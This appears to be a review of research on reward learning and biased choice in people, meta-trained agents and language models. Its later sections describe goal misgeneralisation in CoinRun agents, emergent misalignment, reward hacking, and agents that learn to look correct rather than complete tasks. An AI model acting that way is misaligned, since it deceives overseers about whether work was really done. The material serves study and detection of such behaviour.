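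People may, however, have treated each pair as a separate setting. Range adaptation would then make the same prediction, because a middle option that appears only with a lower one has a range-adapted value of 1 in that pair. In another experiment with 50 people, Molinaro and Collins kept the third option and its payoff on the screen but didn't let people select it, and the preference remained. This makes that explanation less likely, but people could still have compared only the options they could choose.

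The next table shows the estimated share of people whom each account describes best in four data sets. Other models fitted the remaining people better. Gold and colleagues' participants included 47 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder.

| Data | Bonus for the best choice | Range adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Bavard and colleagues, 2018 | 45% | 52% |
| Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri, 2021 | 34% | 19% |
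| Gold and colleagues | 50% | 39% |
| Molinaro and Collins's new experiment | 83% | 9% |

The older experiments barely distinguish the two accounts, so most of the evidence for the internal reward comes from the new design. Hayes and Wedell have proposed another possibility, that people value an outcome by its rank among those they have experienced in that setting. The accounts predict different mistakes, so an agent's designer would want to know which is right. Widening the range of payoffs in a setting changes what a range-adapted agent learns about all the options between the extremes, whereas an agent with a bonus for the best choice changes its values only if a different option becomes the best.

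### The same test for language models

*Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) gave a transfer test to GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B. Every prompt contained a complete record of earlier outcomes, and both models showed the bias. A preprint four months later, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, extended the work to five tasks from human experiments. The journal version, *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (2025), added a check on held-out runs and reached very similar results.

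The four models in the larger study were GPT-3.5, a January 2024 version of GPT-4, Llama-2-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. In one task, they chose between slot machines in four pairs, with average payoffs of \$15 and \$18, \$21 and \$24, \$27 and \$30, and \$33 and \$36. After each choice, the next prompt added the payoffs of both machines. One version of the prompt only listed the payoffs, while another also stated how they compared. Hayes and colleagues ran each model 30 times on each task with each prompt.

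The comparisons raised accuracy within the original pairs from 75% to 82% but reduced it in the transfer test from 77% to 73%. The table shows how often the models, on average, chose the machine that had usually done better in its own pair. The second column gives the rate for an agent that always maximised its payoff, so rates above this indicate the bias. The table omits the fifth task because none of its choices set relative value against true value.

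| Task | Best possible agent | Payoffs only | With comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pairs, payoffs from \$15 to \$36 | 62.5% | 72.1% | 92.6% |
| Bavard and colleagues' wins and losses | 62.5% | 64.3% | 77.6% |
| Two pairs, paying 1 point or nothing | 75.0% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| Four pairs, some sure and some risky | 50.0% | 57.7% | 72.1% |

Some of these errors were large. When the prompt included the comparisons, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mixtral all strongly preferred the \$18 machine to the \$33 machine, because the first had paid more than a \$15 machine and the second had paid less than a \$36 one. Unlike people, who have to remember past payoffs, these models had the whole record in the prompt and could have averaged it.

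Confirmation bias can produce some of the same errors without rescaling. The learning rates fitted to the models were about three times higher for outcomes that confirmed a preference than for outcomes that contradicted it. In the task with two pairs, the machines won 10% and 40% of the time in one pair and 60% and 90% in the other. By the last section's formula, a learner with this ratio comes to estimate a 67% win rate for the 40% machine, which it usually picks, and 33% for the 60% machine, which it usually rejects. But unequal learning rates can't explain the choice of \$18 over \$33. Those two machines' payoffs rarely come within ten dollars of each other, so their averages stay in the right order however the learner weights individual payoffs.

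Hayes and colleagues say that GPT-4, the most advanced model they tested, showed the strongest bias overall. In a smaller version of the first task, it chose a \$21 machine over an \$18 one only once in 57 attempts. They suggest that the bias may grow with a model's capability, at least up to a point. The evidence for this is thin, because GPT-4 also had the highest accuracy in the transfer test, at 85%, and the fitted weight on relative payoffs was similar for all four models.

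They also tested Gemma-7B, a model with no training to follow instructions or hold conversations, to see whether that training causes the bias. It took the locally better machine 61% of the time with the plain prompt, close to the ideal 62.5%, and 91% of the time with the comparisons. With the plain prompt, differences in relative value predicted the activity of 3% of the units in its last hidden layer, and differences in absolute value predicted 19%. With the comparisons, these figures were 72% and 2%. So ordinary training on text is enough to produce the bias, although the wording of the prompt determines how strong it is.

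All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the prompts in the larger study told them to name a machine without explaining why. In the first study, telling the models to estimate each machine's expected payoff before choosing almost eliminated the bias. Newer models that reason before answering might therefore avoid the bias, but they would have to be given the same tests to show this.

Experiments on language models also can't show that the bias arises from reward alone, because the models learn from text in which people often compare things. A cleaner test would train meta-RL networks with noisy, bounded values, some only on choices within fixed pairs and others on choices that also mix the pairs. If the account is right, only the networks trained on fixed pairs should fail the transfer test.

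### Why an agent might learn from the wrong reward

A designer could try to prevent the error by having the agent learn only from the true payoff. But an agent with limited abilities may earn more of that payoff if it learns from something else. Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced this idea, the optimal-reward framework, in 2009. It distinguishes the objective reward, which is what the designer wants, from the subjective reward, which is the signal the agent learns from. The best subjective reward is

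$$f^* = \arg\max_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim p(E)}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim (A_f, E)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right]$$

where $A_f$ is the agent when it learns from $f$, $E$ is an environment, $h$ is the resulting history and $r_t$ is the objective reward. This resembles the equation for bounded optimality, but the search is over rewards instead of programs. If the agent could work out the best policy directly from $r$, no other signal could improve on it. A real learner may have to wander for a long time before it ever receives the objective reward, and a different signal can guide it in the meantime. Evolution faces a similar problem, since animals can't learn by waiting to see how many descendants they have.

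Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, use the framework to ask why people get used to good things and compare what they have with what they want. Their agents learn from

$$f = w_1 r + w_2\,(r - Q) + w_3\,(r - \rho)$$

where $Q$ is the value the agent already expects from its action and $\rho$ is an aspiration level, which the designer sets. The second term represents habituation and the third represents comparison. The researchers searched over the three weights and $\rho$ for the combination that collected the most objective reward in each kind of environment.

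To see what habituation does, take an agent with $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and $w_3 = 0$, whose actions affect only the immediate reward. When it first receives a reward of 1, it expects nothing, so its subjective reward is 2. Once it has learned to expect the reward, its subjective reward is only 1, though the objective reward hasn't changed. In exchange, it learns faster. Its usual update becomes

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(f - Q) = Q + 2\alpha\,(r - Q)$$

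where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, so it adjusts twice as fast when rewards change. In this simple case, doubling the learning rate would work just as well. Habituation can only do something more when an action also affects later rewards.

Comparing each reward $r$ with a reference level $\rho$ can make an agent explore. Suppose an agent learns only from $r - \rho$, values each restaurant by its last meal there, gives untried restaurants a value of 0, and always goes to the restaurant with the highest value. With $\rho = 0$, it stays permanently at the first restaurant that serves a meal worth more than 0, even if the meal is poor. With $\rho = 5$, a meal worth 4 gives the restaurant a value of −1, so the agent tries new restaurants until one serves a meal worth more than 5. The change in reward alone produces the behavior Simon called satisficing.

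Dubey and colleagues found in simulations that agents with habituation and comparison learned faster and collected significantly more objective reward than standard agents in a wide range of environments. The benefits were largest where rewards were rare or changed over time. Comparison encouraged the agents to explore, and habituation made comparison more useful in these environments.

But the agents did worse when their aspirations were too high. If the restaurant agent has an aspiration of 8 in a town with a hundred restaurants, none worth more than 6, it tries all hundred before it settles, and even the best meal gives it a subjective reward of −2. If the restaurants are also nearly identical, the search gains it almost nothing. Dubey and colleagues likewise found that with many similar options, their agents did no better than before and remained constantly dissatisfied.

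"Dissatisfied" here means that the agent's subjective reward stays low. Dubey and colleagues assume that subjective reward represents momentary happiness, which they acknowledge is a simplification. They suggest that the same mechanism may help explain depression, materialism and overconsumption in people. An agent that compares every reward with a standard it can never reach has a reason to keep looking for more. But the simulations show only how much reward the agents collect and what signal they learn from, so the extension to people is an analogy.

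An aspiration level can also be wrong because the agent has moved. If a designer picks $\rho = 5$ for one town and the agent moves to another where meals are worth between 6 and 10, the agent stays at the first restaurant it tries, where each meal may be worth up to 4 less than one at the best restaurant. In a town where no meal is worth more than 4, the agent tries every restaurant before it settles.

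### A mistaken value, not a mistaken belief

The insect agent had a false expectation about the world, which thirty measurements nearly corrected. A range-adapted player can err without any false expectation. It may know exactly how often each machine wins, but the value it stores for a machine leaves out the size of the prize. A thousand more plays in the poor casino wouldn't correct this, because the player would still value the better machine there at 0.75.

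Feedback on choices between the casinos would only partly help. If the player treats the rich 25% machine and the poor 75% machine as a new setting, rewards there range from 0 to 10. A prize of 1 now counts as 0.1, so the poor machine's value falls from 0.75 towards 0.075, and the player soon learns to choose the rich machine. But when the player goes back to the poor casino, it picks the bad machine, because that machine still has a value of 0.25 while the good one has 0.075. As long as the player keeps a single rescaled value for each machine, fixing the error in one setting can create a new one in another.

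Two results from Bavard and colleagues suggest that people's errors also lie in the values they store. First, a rival model that learned true payoffs and rescaled them only at the moment of choice fitted people's choices worse, because its stored values were correct and it couldn't produce the reversals in the transfer test. Second, the researchers asked people after learning whether the symbols had come in fixed pairs and how many pairs there were. Those who answered correctly tended to have a higher $\omega$, so a better understanding of the task went with more relative values.

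The separation is incomplete in people. When Molinaro and Collins asked participants to estimate what each option was worth, participants gave different estimates for two options that had paid the same, so the distortion also affected what they reported. They may have based their estimates on how good each option seemed, or misremembered the payoffs.

Language models with the full record in the prompt still have access to the true payoffs. This may be why asking them to estimate the payoffs first nearly removed the bias. The casino player, however, kept only the number 0.75, so it can't work out the size of the prize until it plays the machine again.

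## How closely the agents match people

Agents and people have made the same kinds of mistake in most of the experiments so far, but perhaps not for the same reason. Suppose a person sees the three insects of 16, 12 and 15 cm and estimates the species mean at 12 cm, below the 13.8 cm that Bayes' rule gives. Two agents also answer 12 cm. One is Bayesian, but it trained on species whose means had a standard deviation of only 1.07 cm. The other uses a fixed rule that moves its estimate 46% of the way from 10 cm to the average measurement, however many measurements there are.

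| Test | Bayesian agent | Fixed-rule agent |
|---|---|---|
| Three measurements averaging 14.3 cm | 12.0 cm | 12.0 cm |
| Thirty measurements with the same average | 13.9 cm | 12.0 cm |
| Three measurements, after experience of species that vary by 3 cm | 13.8 cm | 12.0 cm |

Both agents err in the same direction as the person, but this is the weakest evidence that the errors share a cause. A match in the size of the error and in individual answers over many questions is stronger evidence, because few wrong explanations will fit all of them. The strongest evidence is that an agent's answers change in the same way as the person's after the same new experience. If an experimenter gets the person used to more varied species and the person's answer moves to 13.8 cm, the fixed rule is wrong, however well it fitted the earlier answers.

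Most of the results in earlier sections match people only in direction. In Dasgupta and colleagues' urn experiment, people changed in the same direction as the networks but only a fifth as much. Frydman and Jin also found the change they predicted when they altered the payoffs people were used to, but they derived the prediction by hand rather than by training an agent.

### Tasks written by a language model

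The broadest comparison between meta-trained networks and people covers 15 experiments. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) had the language model Claude 2 write the training tasks. They asked it to name pairs of everyday quantities, such as calorie intake and weight, and then to give 20 pairs of numbers for each, which produced about 10,000 tasks. They trained a network to predict each number from the examples before it, then froze its weights. They used no human choices in the training. They call the method ecologically rational meta-learned inference, or ERMI.

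A straight line best described about 75% of these tasks, and most of the lines sloped upwards and passed close to zero. People seem to expect similar lines. They learn rising lines more easily than falling ones, and when they extend a line beyond the points they have seen, their answers are biased towards a line through zero. ERMI showed both tendencies. Its mean squared error was 0.53 on rising lines and 0.93 on falling ones.

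ERMI also came fairly close to the curves that individuals drew. In one experiment, 177 people drew curves through 24 scatter plots. Jagadish and colleagues compared ERMI with a network trained on a prior that researchers had written by hand, in which rising lines were eight times as common as falling ones. ERMI's error in predicting people's curves was a third lower when the points filled the graph (0.017 against 0.026), and about half as large when people drew beyond the points (0.022 against 0.042). This is the researchers' most convincing result because they fitted no parameters to people's curves. But they compared ERMI only with the hand-written prior, so the result doesn't show how close ERMI is to the best possible account of those curves.

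### Learning categories

For category learning, Claude 2 wrote tasks such as telling healthy foods from unhealthy ones by their sodium, fat and protein. Jagadish and colleagues then tested a network trained on these tasks on a classic set of six problems, in which people learn to sort shapes that vary in three ways, such as size, colour and outline. The table shows average error rates.

| Problem | People | ERMI | Network with hand-written prior |
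|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1: one feature decides | 2.0% | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| Type 2: two features decide in combination | 5.7% | 8.9% | 40.9% |
| Type 3: a rule with exceptions | 10.2% | 8.6% | 24.0% |
| Type 4: a rule with exceptions | 11.2% | 8.3% | 14.3% |
| Type 5: a rule with exceptions | 12.1% | 8.9% | 28.8% |
| Type 6: learners must memorise every item | 20.5% | 11.7% | 42.0% |

ERMI is much closer to people than the other network is. Its order of difficulty matches people's only for the easiest and hardest problems, although Jagadish and colleagues report that the order is the same. Of the four problems in between, Type 2 was by far the easiest for people but the hardest for ERMI, though ERMI's error rates on those four differ by less than one percentage point. The researchers chose the amount of noise in ERMI's choices to bring its error rates as close as possible to people's, so its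 overall level of error is weak evidence of a match.

The study compared the models on individual choices by estimating the share of people whom each model describes best. ERMI had one parameter fitted to each person, which set how random its choices were.

| Experiment | ERMI | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Types 1 to 4, 96 adults | 43% | Anderson's Bayesian model of categories, 41% |
| Categories with six features, 60 adults | 32% | Comparison with remembered examples, 24%; simple rules, 20% |
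| Choices between options with two features | 73% | All four rivals together, 27% |
| Choices between options with four features | 63% | All four rivals together, 37% |

The first row is effectively a tie, since each figure has a standard error of 5 points. Anderson's model may have had an unfair advantage, because the comparison didn't penalise it for three parameters taken from an earlier study. ERMI leads in the second row, but for about two thirds of the people, one of the other models fits better.

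The last two rows are less decisive than they look, because the results depend on which rival models were included. The choices come from the version of Binz and colleagues' alien competitions in which students knew neither the ranking nor the direction of the features. The rivals were one-reason choice, equal weighting, an ordinary neural network, and a network meta-trained on the experiment's own kind of task with no capacity limit. They did not include the capacity-limited network, which described most students best in the original study. The model trained on realistic tasks therefore predicted these choices better than the one trained on the experiment's true statistics, but nobody has shown that it predicts them better than the capacity-limited network does.

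Jagadish and colleagues also changed the training tasks to see whether the network's rule would change as people's had. The Gini coefficient of its weights averaged 0.34 when they asked Claude 2 to list features in order of importance, 0.07 when they asked it to make high values always good, and 0.18 when they asked for neither. This order fits what students did. The researchers describe 0.34 as a one-reason strategy, but weights of 6, 4, 2 and 1, which use all four features, would give nearly the same coefficient. The training tasks may explain why the network didn't rely more on one feature. Even when Claude 2 was asked to order the features, the first was the most predictive in only 52% of tasks, barely more than the 44% without the request.

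### Realistic tasks or human opinions

ERMI is meant to show that people are adapted to their environment. That conclusion requires Claude 2's tasks to resemble the environment, not just people's beliefs about it. For example, skill might level off with practice while people write as if it rises in a straight line. A language model trained on their writing may then generate tasks with straight-line relationships, and a network trained on those tasks will share people's bias. The network would still match people, but the match would explain the bias in their judgments by a bias in their writing.

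Claude 2 may have written the sort of task that psychologists tend to invent, because each prompt began "I am a psychologist who wants to run" an experiment and asked for targets that were predictable from the features. Jagadish and colleagues note that the generated data may already reflect human cognitive limits.

They checked the tasks against 60 real regression datasets and 28 real classification datasets, and found similar statistics. This helps, but people chose which datasets to collect, and the researchers kept only the most predictive features of each. The choice of language model mattered too. In a small trial, GPT-4 often drew its numbers from a uniform distribution, and its tasks resembled those from a hand-written prior. Jagadish and colleagues rejected it because its tasks lacked diversity. This was a sensible decision, but it means that two language models gave two different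 pictures of the same world. (A later model, Llama 3.1, did produce choice tasks of similar quality to Claude 2's.)

Claude 2 didn't show people's pattern of difficulty when it did the six category problems itself, so ERMI can't have inherited the pattern from how Claude 2 solves such problems. ERMI could still have inherited Claude 2's beliefs about how the world works. To test this, researchers could collect real measurements of the quantities that Claude 2 named, train a second network on them, and see which network predicts people's behavior better.

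### What people find easy and agents find hard

People's success with Type 2 suggests that they are good at finding short rules, even ones that a single straight boundary can't express. In *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) found a much clearer difference of this kind. Players had to uncover all the red tiles on a 7 × 7 grid of covered tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. On rule boards, a few simple rules generated the pattern of red tiles, which formed a chain, a tree or a loop.

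The researchers also needed boards with the same statistics but no such rules. They trained a network to predict each tile's colour from the other 48, then used its predictions to generate new boards from random starting colours. The new boards matched the rule-based ones in their balance of red and blue and in how often neighbouring tiles had the same colour.

Twenty-five people played each kind of board without any training, and they did better on the rule boards, where they uncovered fewer blue tiles. Meta-RL agents, which trained on one kind or the other for a million episodes, did better on the look-alike boards. People beat the agents on both kinds. When Kumar and colleagues gave the agents a first layer suited to detecting local patterns, the agents beat people on the look-alike boards but still lost to them on the rule boards, which suggests that the agents weren't simply poor players.

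The change in success rates over the course of a board suggests why. On rule boards, people found red tiles at a higher rate in the second half than in the first, as expected if they had worked out the shape and were following it, while the agents' success rate fell. On look-alike boards, the agents improved and people didn't.

These agents were trained on the same distribution they were tested on, so a mismatch can't explain the difference. Either the network or its training fell short of the best policy, and did so in a different way from people. Training on realistic tasks therefore doesn't always produce a human-like agent.

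A second study, *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022), built boards from people's expectations. Each participant saw a 4 × 4 board with one tile hidden and guessed its colour, assuming that a very simple rule had produced the board. The next participant saw the updated board with a different tile hidden. The 500 most common boards became the tasks. An agent trained on these human boards still did better on look-alikes, which it had never seen, while people did better on the human boards.

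The researchers then gave agents a second thing to learn. While playing, the agent also had to predict a list of numbers $\psi$ that encoded a description of the hidden board. Training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + c\,\mathrm{MSE}(\hat{\psi}, \psi)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, $\hat{\psi}$ is the agent's prediction, MSE is the mean squared error and $c$ sets how much it counts. The effect depended on who or what had written the description.

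| Description the agent had to predict | Better on |
|---|---|
| None | look-alike boards |
| A list of the rows and columns of red tiles | look-alike boards |
| The board itself, tile by tile | neither |
| A drawing program built from basic moves | neither (slight lead for human boards) |
| A drawing program with reusable parts | human boards |
| People's own descriptions | human boards |

People described boards with phrases like "U shape", which compress a board into a few words, and the programs with reusable parts compress boards in a similar way. Learning to predict these descriptions made the agent better on human boards and worse on look-alike boards, so it became more like people, not just more skilled.

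This result shows that researchers can make an agent's preferences more human, but an agent that learns from people's words is no longer evidence that reward alone produces a human bias. The programs are more interesting here because they contain no human text, although the boards behind them came from human guesses and the researchers chose the basic moves.

### Agents that learn too well

An agent can also differ from living creatures because it is closer to optimal. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) compare learning rules without first guessing what they are. They train a recurrent network of a few units to predict one animal's choices, then plot how each outcome changes the network's preference. In every dataset the researchers tested, these networks predicted animals' choices more accurately than over 30 standard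 models, including ideal Bayesian learners.

One task has two stages. Suppose that going left usually leads to room 1 and going right to room 2. One room gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap without warning. A rat goes left, ends up in room 2 by chance and gets a reward. A Bayesian learner would multiply its odds that room 2 is the better room by four, so it should lean towards going right. But repeated rewards of this kind left the networks fitted to rats with almost no preference between left and right. None of the standard models showed this pattern.

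Ji-An and colleagues then used meta-RL to train an agent to maximise reward on a two-stage task. After each outcome, the agent's preferences changed much as a Bayesian learner's would, with small deviations that depended on its earlier history. They did not change as the animals' preferences did. Earlier researchers had concluded that such agents planned ahead using a learned model of the task, based on how often the agents repeated a choice after each type of outcome. Other strategies can produce the same average repeat rates, so there is good reason to compare trial-by-trial changes before deciding that two learners work the same way.

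The method needs a lot of data, between 500 and 3,000 trials per animal. First training a larger network on many individuals reduced this to about 350 trials in one task. The researchers also used this approach to fit human choices in three tasks, so the same plots could show whether meta-RL agents learn as people do.

A limit on capacity might make an agent less optimal and more lifelike. Correa, Griffiths and Daw, in *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that this is enough. A small network's memory still consists of a few smoothly varying numbers, whereas people and animals often seem to follow discrete rules, such as staying after a win and switching after a loss, or to remember particular trials. They therefore search for short programs, scoring each program $\pi$ by

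$$\beta V(\pi) + \log p(\pi)$$

where $V$ is its expected reward, $p$ is higher for simpler programs, and $\beta$ sets how much reward matters relative to simplicity. On a two-lever task with 20 pulls, one good program simply adds up the wins on each lever, ignores losses, and chooses somewhat at random in favour of the higher total. It would look like an optimistic learner, although its only purpose is to earn well with little code.

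A program's simplicity depends on the programming language, however. In the language Correa and colleagues use, each whole number is half as probable as the one before it. They use this to explain why people choose more randomly when they have six choices left than when they have one. A program needs a large number to make its first choice less random. In a longer game, the growing totals make later choices less random anyway, so the large number helps less. If large numbers were as probable as small ones, this explanation would fail.

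### The flexibility objection

Every rational model includes such choices. Binz and colleagues point out that no learning algorithm outperforms another when averaged over all possible problems, so "optimal" is defined only once a researcher specifies the problem. Critics of Bayesian psychology, including Jones and Love (2011) and Bowers and Davis (2012), have objected to the freedom this gives the modeller.

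Any answer is optimal in some environment. In the insect example, even an answer of 18 cm, which is longer than any of the insects measured, is optimal if species average about 43 cm and vary by 3 cm. Meta-learning has the same problem, because a meta-trained network can in principle reproduce any behaviour that a Bayesian model can. It also gives the researcher more to adjust, including the network's size, noise, reward and training length.

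One reply is that an assumption chosen to fit one answer also constrains the others. If the assumed environment makes 12 cm the right answer after three measurements, it makes 13.9 cm the right answer after thirty, so a person who still says 12 cm shows that the assumption is wrong. The objection is therefore strongest when researchers fit and test a model on the same choices, and weaker when they use the same settings to predict new choices. It applies quite strongly to Chen and colleagues' gamble-choosing agent, because they refitted it for each experiment. It applies less to Howes and colleagues' model, which also predicted choices that they had not fitted it to.

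Researchers can also take the environment from an independent source, as ERMI does. The objection therefore mostly doesn't apply to ERMI's predictions of people's curves, since nothing in the network was fitted to people, though the choice of language model left some room for adjustment. It still partly applies to the results on categories, because the noise was fitted. However, the mismatch on Type 2 shows that this noise setting could not make the model fit everything.

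Modellers have the least freedom to adjust a model to fit the results when the experiment changes what people are used to. In Dasgupta and colleagues' urn experiment, the researchers set the questions for both people and networks, so the objection doesn't apply to the direction of the effect, though it still applies to the size, because a larger network would have changed less. Frydman and Jin went further in their experiment on probabilities by measuring people's expectations directly instead of inferring them from the choices to be explained.

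Researchers cannchange the environment a person grew up in, but people's environments already differ. Jagadish and colleagues suggest generating tasks from information about each participant and training a separate network for each participant. Suppose a farmer's network and an accountant's network then differed in the same way as the two people, with nothing fitted to either person's choices. The researchers' freedom to choose the training environment could not explain that match.

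## Using the agents to detect misgeneralised values

An agent that chooses badly in a new setting may have a false belief, too little precision, or the wrong learned goal. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Such an agent can do more harm than an incompetent one because it pursues the wrong goal effectively.

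### The coin and the wall

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

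In training, running right and running to the wall had both always led to the coin. To find out which goal the agents had learned, the researchers made the end wall permeable. An agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. The estimates of the network's critic, which predicts future reward during training, were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. So a single training run with the correct reward had produced two different wrong goals in one network.

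Another of their agents earned reward only for opening chests, each of which needed a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though it could use only half of them. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because it happened more often than opening chests. This is another example of the optimal-reward idea, with key collecting standing in for the true reward.

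More varied training often helps. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was cheese near one corner, agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another remedy, in which an agent continues training on levels with moved coins and learns the right goal without receiving any reward there.

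To tell a wrong goal from a loss of skill, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. One is that the agent is heading for some goal, and the other is that it follows a fixed rule linking what is in front of it to a move. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

where $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of the path under the goal explanation and $p_{\text{dev}}$ its probability under the fixed-rule explanation. They checked this on a small grid with paths they had generated themselves. For paths that led efficiently to the wrong square, the goal explanation was about eight million times more probable. For paths that wandered because the agent had lost its skill, the method gave only a 7% chance that the agent was pursuing a goal. The check was possible because the researchers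 knew how they had made each path. For large environments, the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

### Larger models

Cases in language models are less clear-cut. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses goal misgeneralisation alongside emergent misalignment, in which further training on one narrow subject makes a language model behave badly on many others. Training on harmful advice or examples of reward hacking (scoring well on a task without really doing it) can cause emergent misalignment. This is strong evidence that the effects of training can spread in unintended ways. But a broad change in behaviour doesn't identify a single goal that the model now pursues, and there is no obvious test for one comparable to moving the coin in CoinRun.

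*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a language-model agent could acquire a wrong goal. If human feedback rewards answers that look correct, the agent may learn to look correct instead of completing the task. In a long task, a small difference between these goals can affect many actions before anyone notices. One proposed safeguard is a process reward model, which scores each step of an agent's reasoning. Most of the evidence for these models comes from mathematics, and it doesn't show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong goal during a long task.

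### Why biased agents could be good test subjects

Researchers need cases with known answers to test a detection method, and people can't easily provide them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, consider collecting people's choices together with their true preferences. The experimenter would have to infer those preferences from what people did or said, and a wrong assumption about their biases would make the inferred preferences wrong. Chan and colleagues therefore simulated people and chose their biases and rewards.

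Trained agents with human-like biases offer a similar advantage, because their builders know the training reward, the training tasks and the agents' limits. The agents also err for different reasons. The insect agent has a false expectation, the gamble-choosing agent makes noisy calculations, and the casino player stores values that leave out the size of the prize. A good detection method should flag the casino player's values but not the insect agent's.

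Knowing the training reward doesn't tell researchers what the agent learned to pursue. CoinRun's designers knew that they had rewarded the coin, but they still needed the permeable-wall experiment to learn what their agents were doing. To test a detection method on a trained agent, researchers therefore need to know both the intended reward and the goal that the agent's choices actually follow. They can write an internal reward signal into the agent themselves, or establish its goal with experiments whose results are withheld from the detection method.

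### Why choices alone don't reveal values

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from behaviour, and usually assumes that the agent chooses optimally, apart from some random noise in some cases. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider IRL without this assumption.

In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and can either call or fold. She has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has judged from the odds that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, yet they lead to the same choice.

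Armstrong and Mindermann call the procedure that turns a reward into behaviour a planner. If $R$ is the reward, $p$ the planner and $\pi$ the observed policy, any pair with

$$p(R) = \pi$$

fits the behaviour perfectly. Suppose an agent takes the poor casino's 75% machine, which pays 1, over the rich casino's 25% machine, which pays 10. Each row of this table explains the choice.

| Reward | Planner |
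|---|---|
| Money | Divides each prize by its casino's range, then takes the higher average |
| Number of wins | Takes the higher average |
| 1 for taking the poor machine, 0 for the rich one | Takes the highest reward |
| −1 for taking the poor machine, 0 for the rich one | Takes the lowest reward |
| 0 for everything | Always takes the poor machine |

Further experiments can test whether the agent values money or the number of wins, but they can't rule out the last three explanations. A reward function that favours whatever the agent does, or a planner that ignores the reward, can fit any behaviour in any number of environments.

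Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out these contrived ones if simplicity means the length of the shortest program. Given the shortest program that describes any planner and reward that fit, a few more lines can run the planner to get the policy, then build one of the contrived pairs from it. The contrived pairs are therefore never much longer than the shortest explanation. A few lines can also reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner minimise it, so simplicity can't even distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

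Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would consider correct is longer than the contrived ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias, such as how much more an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. The whole argument depends on using a reasonable programming language. The conclusion that behaviour alone is insufficient doesn't depend on the conjecture or the choice of language.

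Some added assumption about the reward or the planner is therefore necessary. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the assumption behind computational rationality, that apparent biases are the best response to limited computation in some ancestral environment. They think it is extremely difficult to apply to people, and point out that it wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. Both problems are smaller for trained agents, because researchers can rerun the training tasks that serve as the ancestral environment and check how far the learned goal departs from the training reward.

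*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that identifying a reward from behaviour requires a restriction, such as fixing the reward of one reference action in every state. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that an inferred reward can transfer to new environments if the observed environments differ enough in how actions lead to new states. Such results still require an assumed link between reward and choice. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), behaviour also only partly identifies an agent's model of the world, which limits how well anyone can predict its actions after its environment changes.

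### Inferring reward from agents with known biases

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, inferred preferences, beliefs and biases together. They studied agents that discount a reward $d$ steps away by

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

where $k$ sets how strongly the agent favours the present. With $k = 1$ and steps of one day, \$110 in 31 days counts for 3.44 and \$100 in 30 days for 3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, the \$100 counts for 100 and the \$110 for only 55, and the agent takes the \$100.

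In their test, an agent walked through a small town three times and ate at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. On the way to the café, it took a long detour that avoided a doughnut shop. A model without this kind of discounting inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. The full model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café and took the detour to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% also thought the agent preferred the café. The agreement is suggestive, but the human majority was too small to distinguish from an even split, and the model's inferences were checked only against people's opinions.

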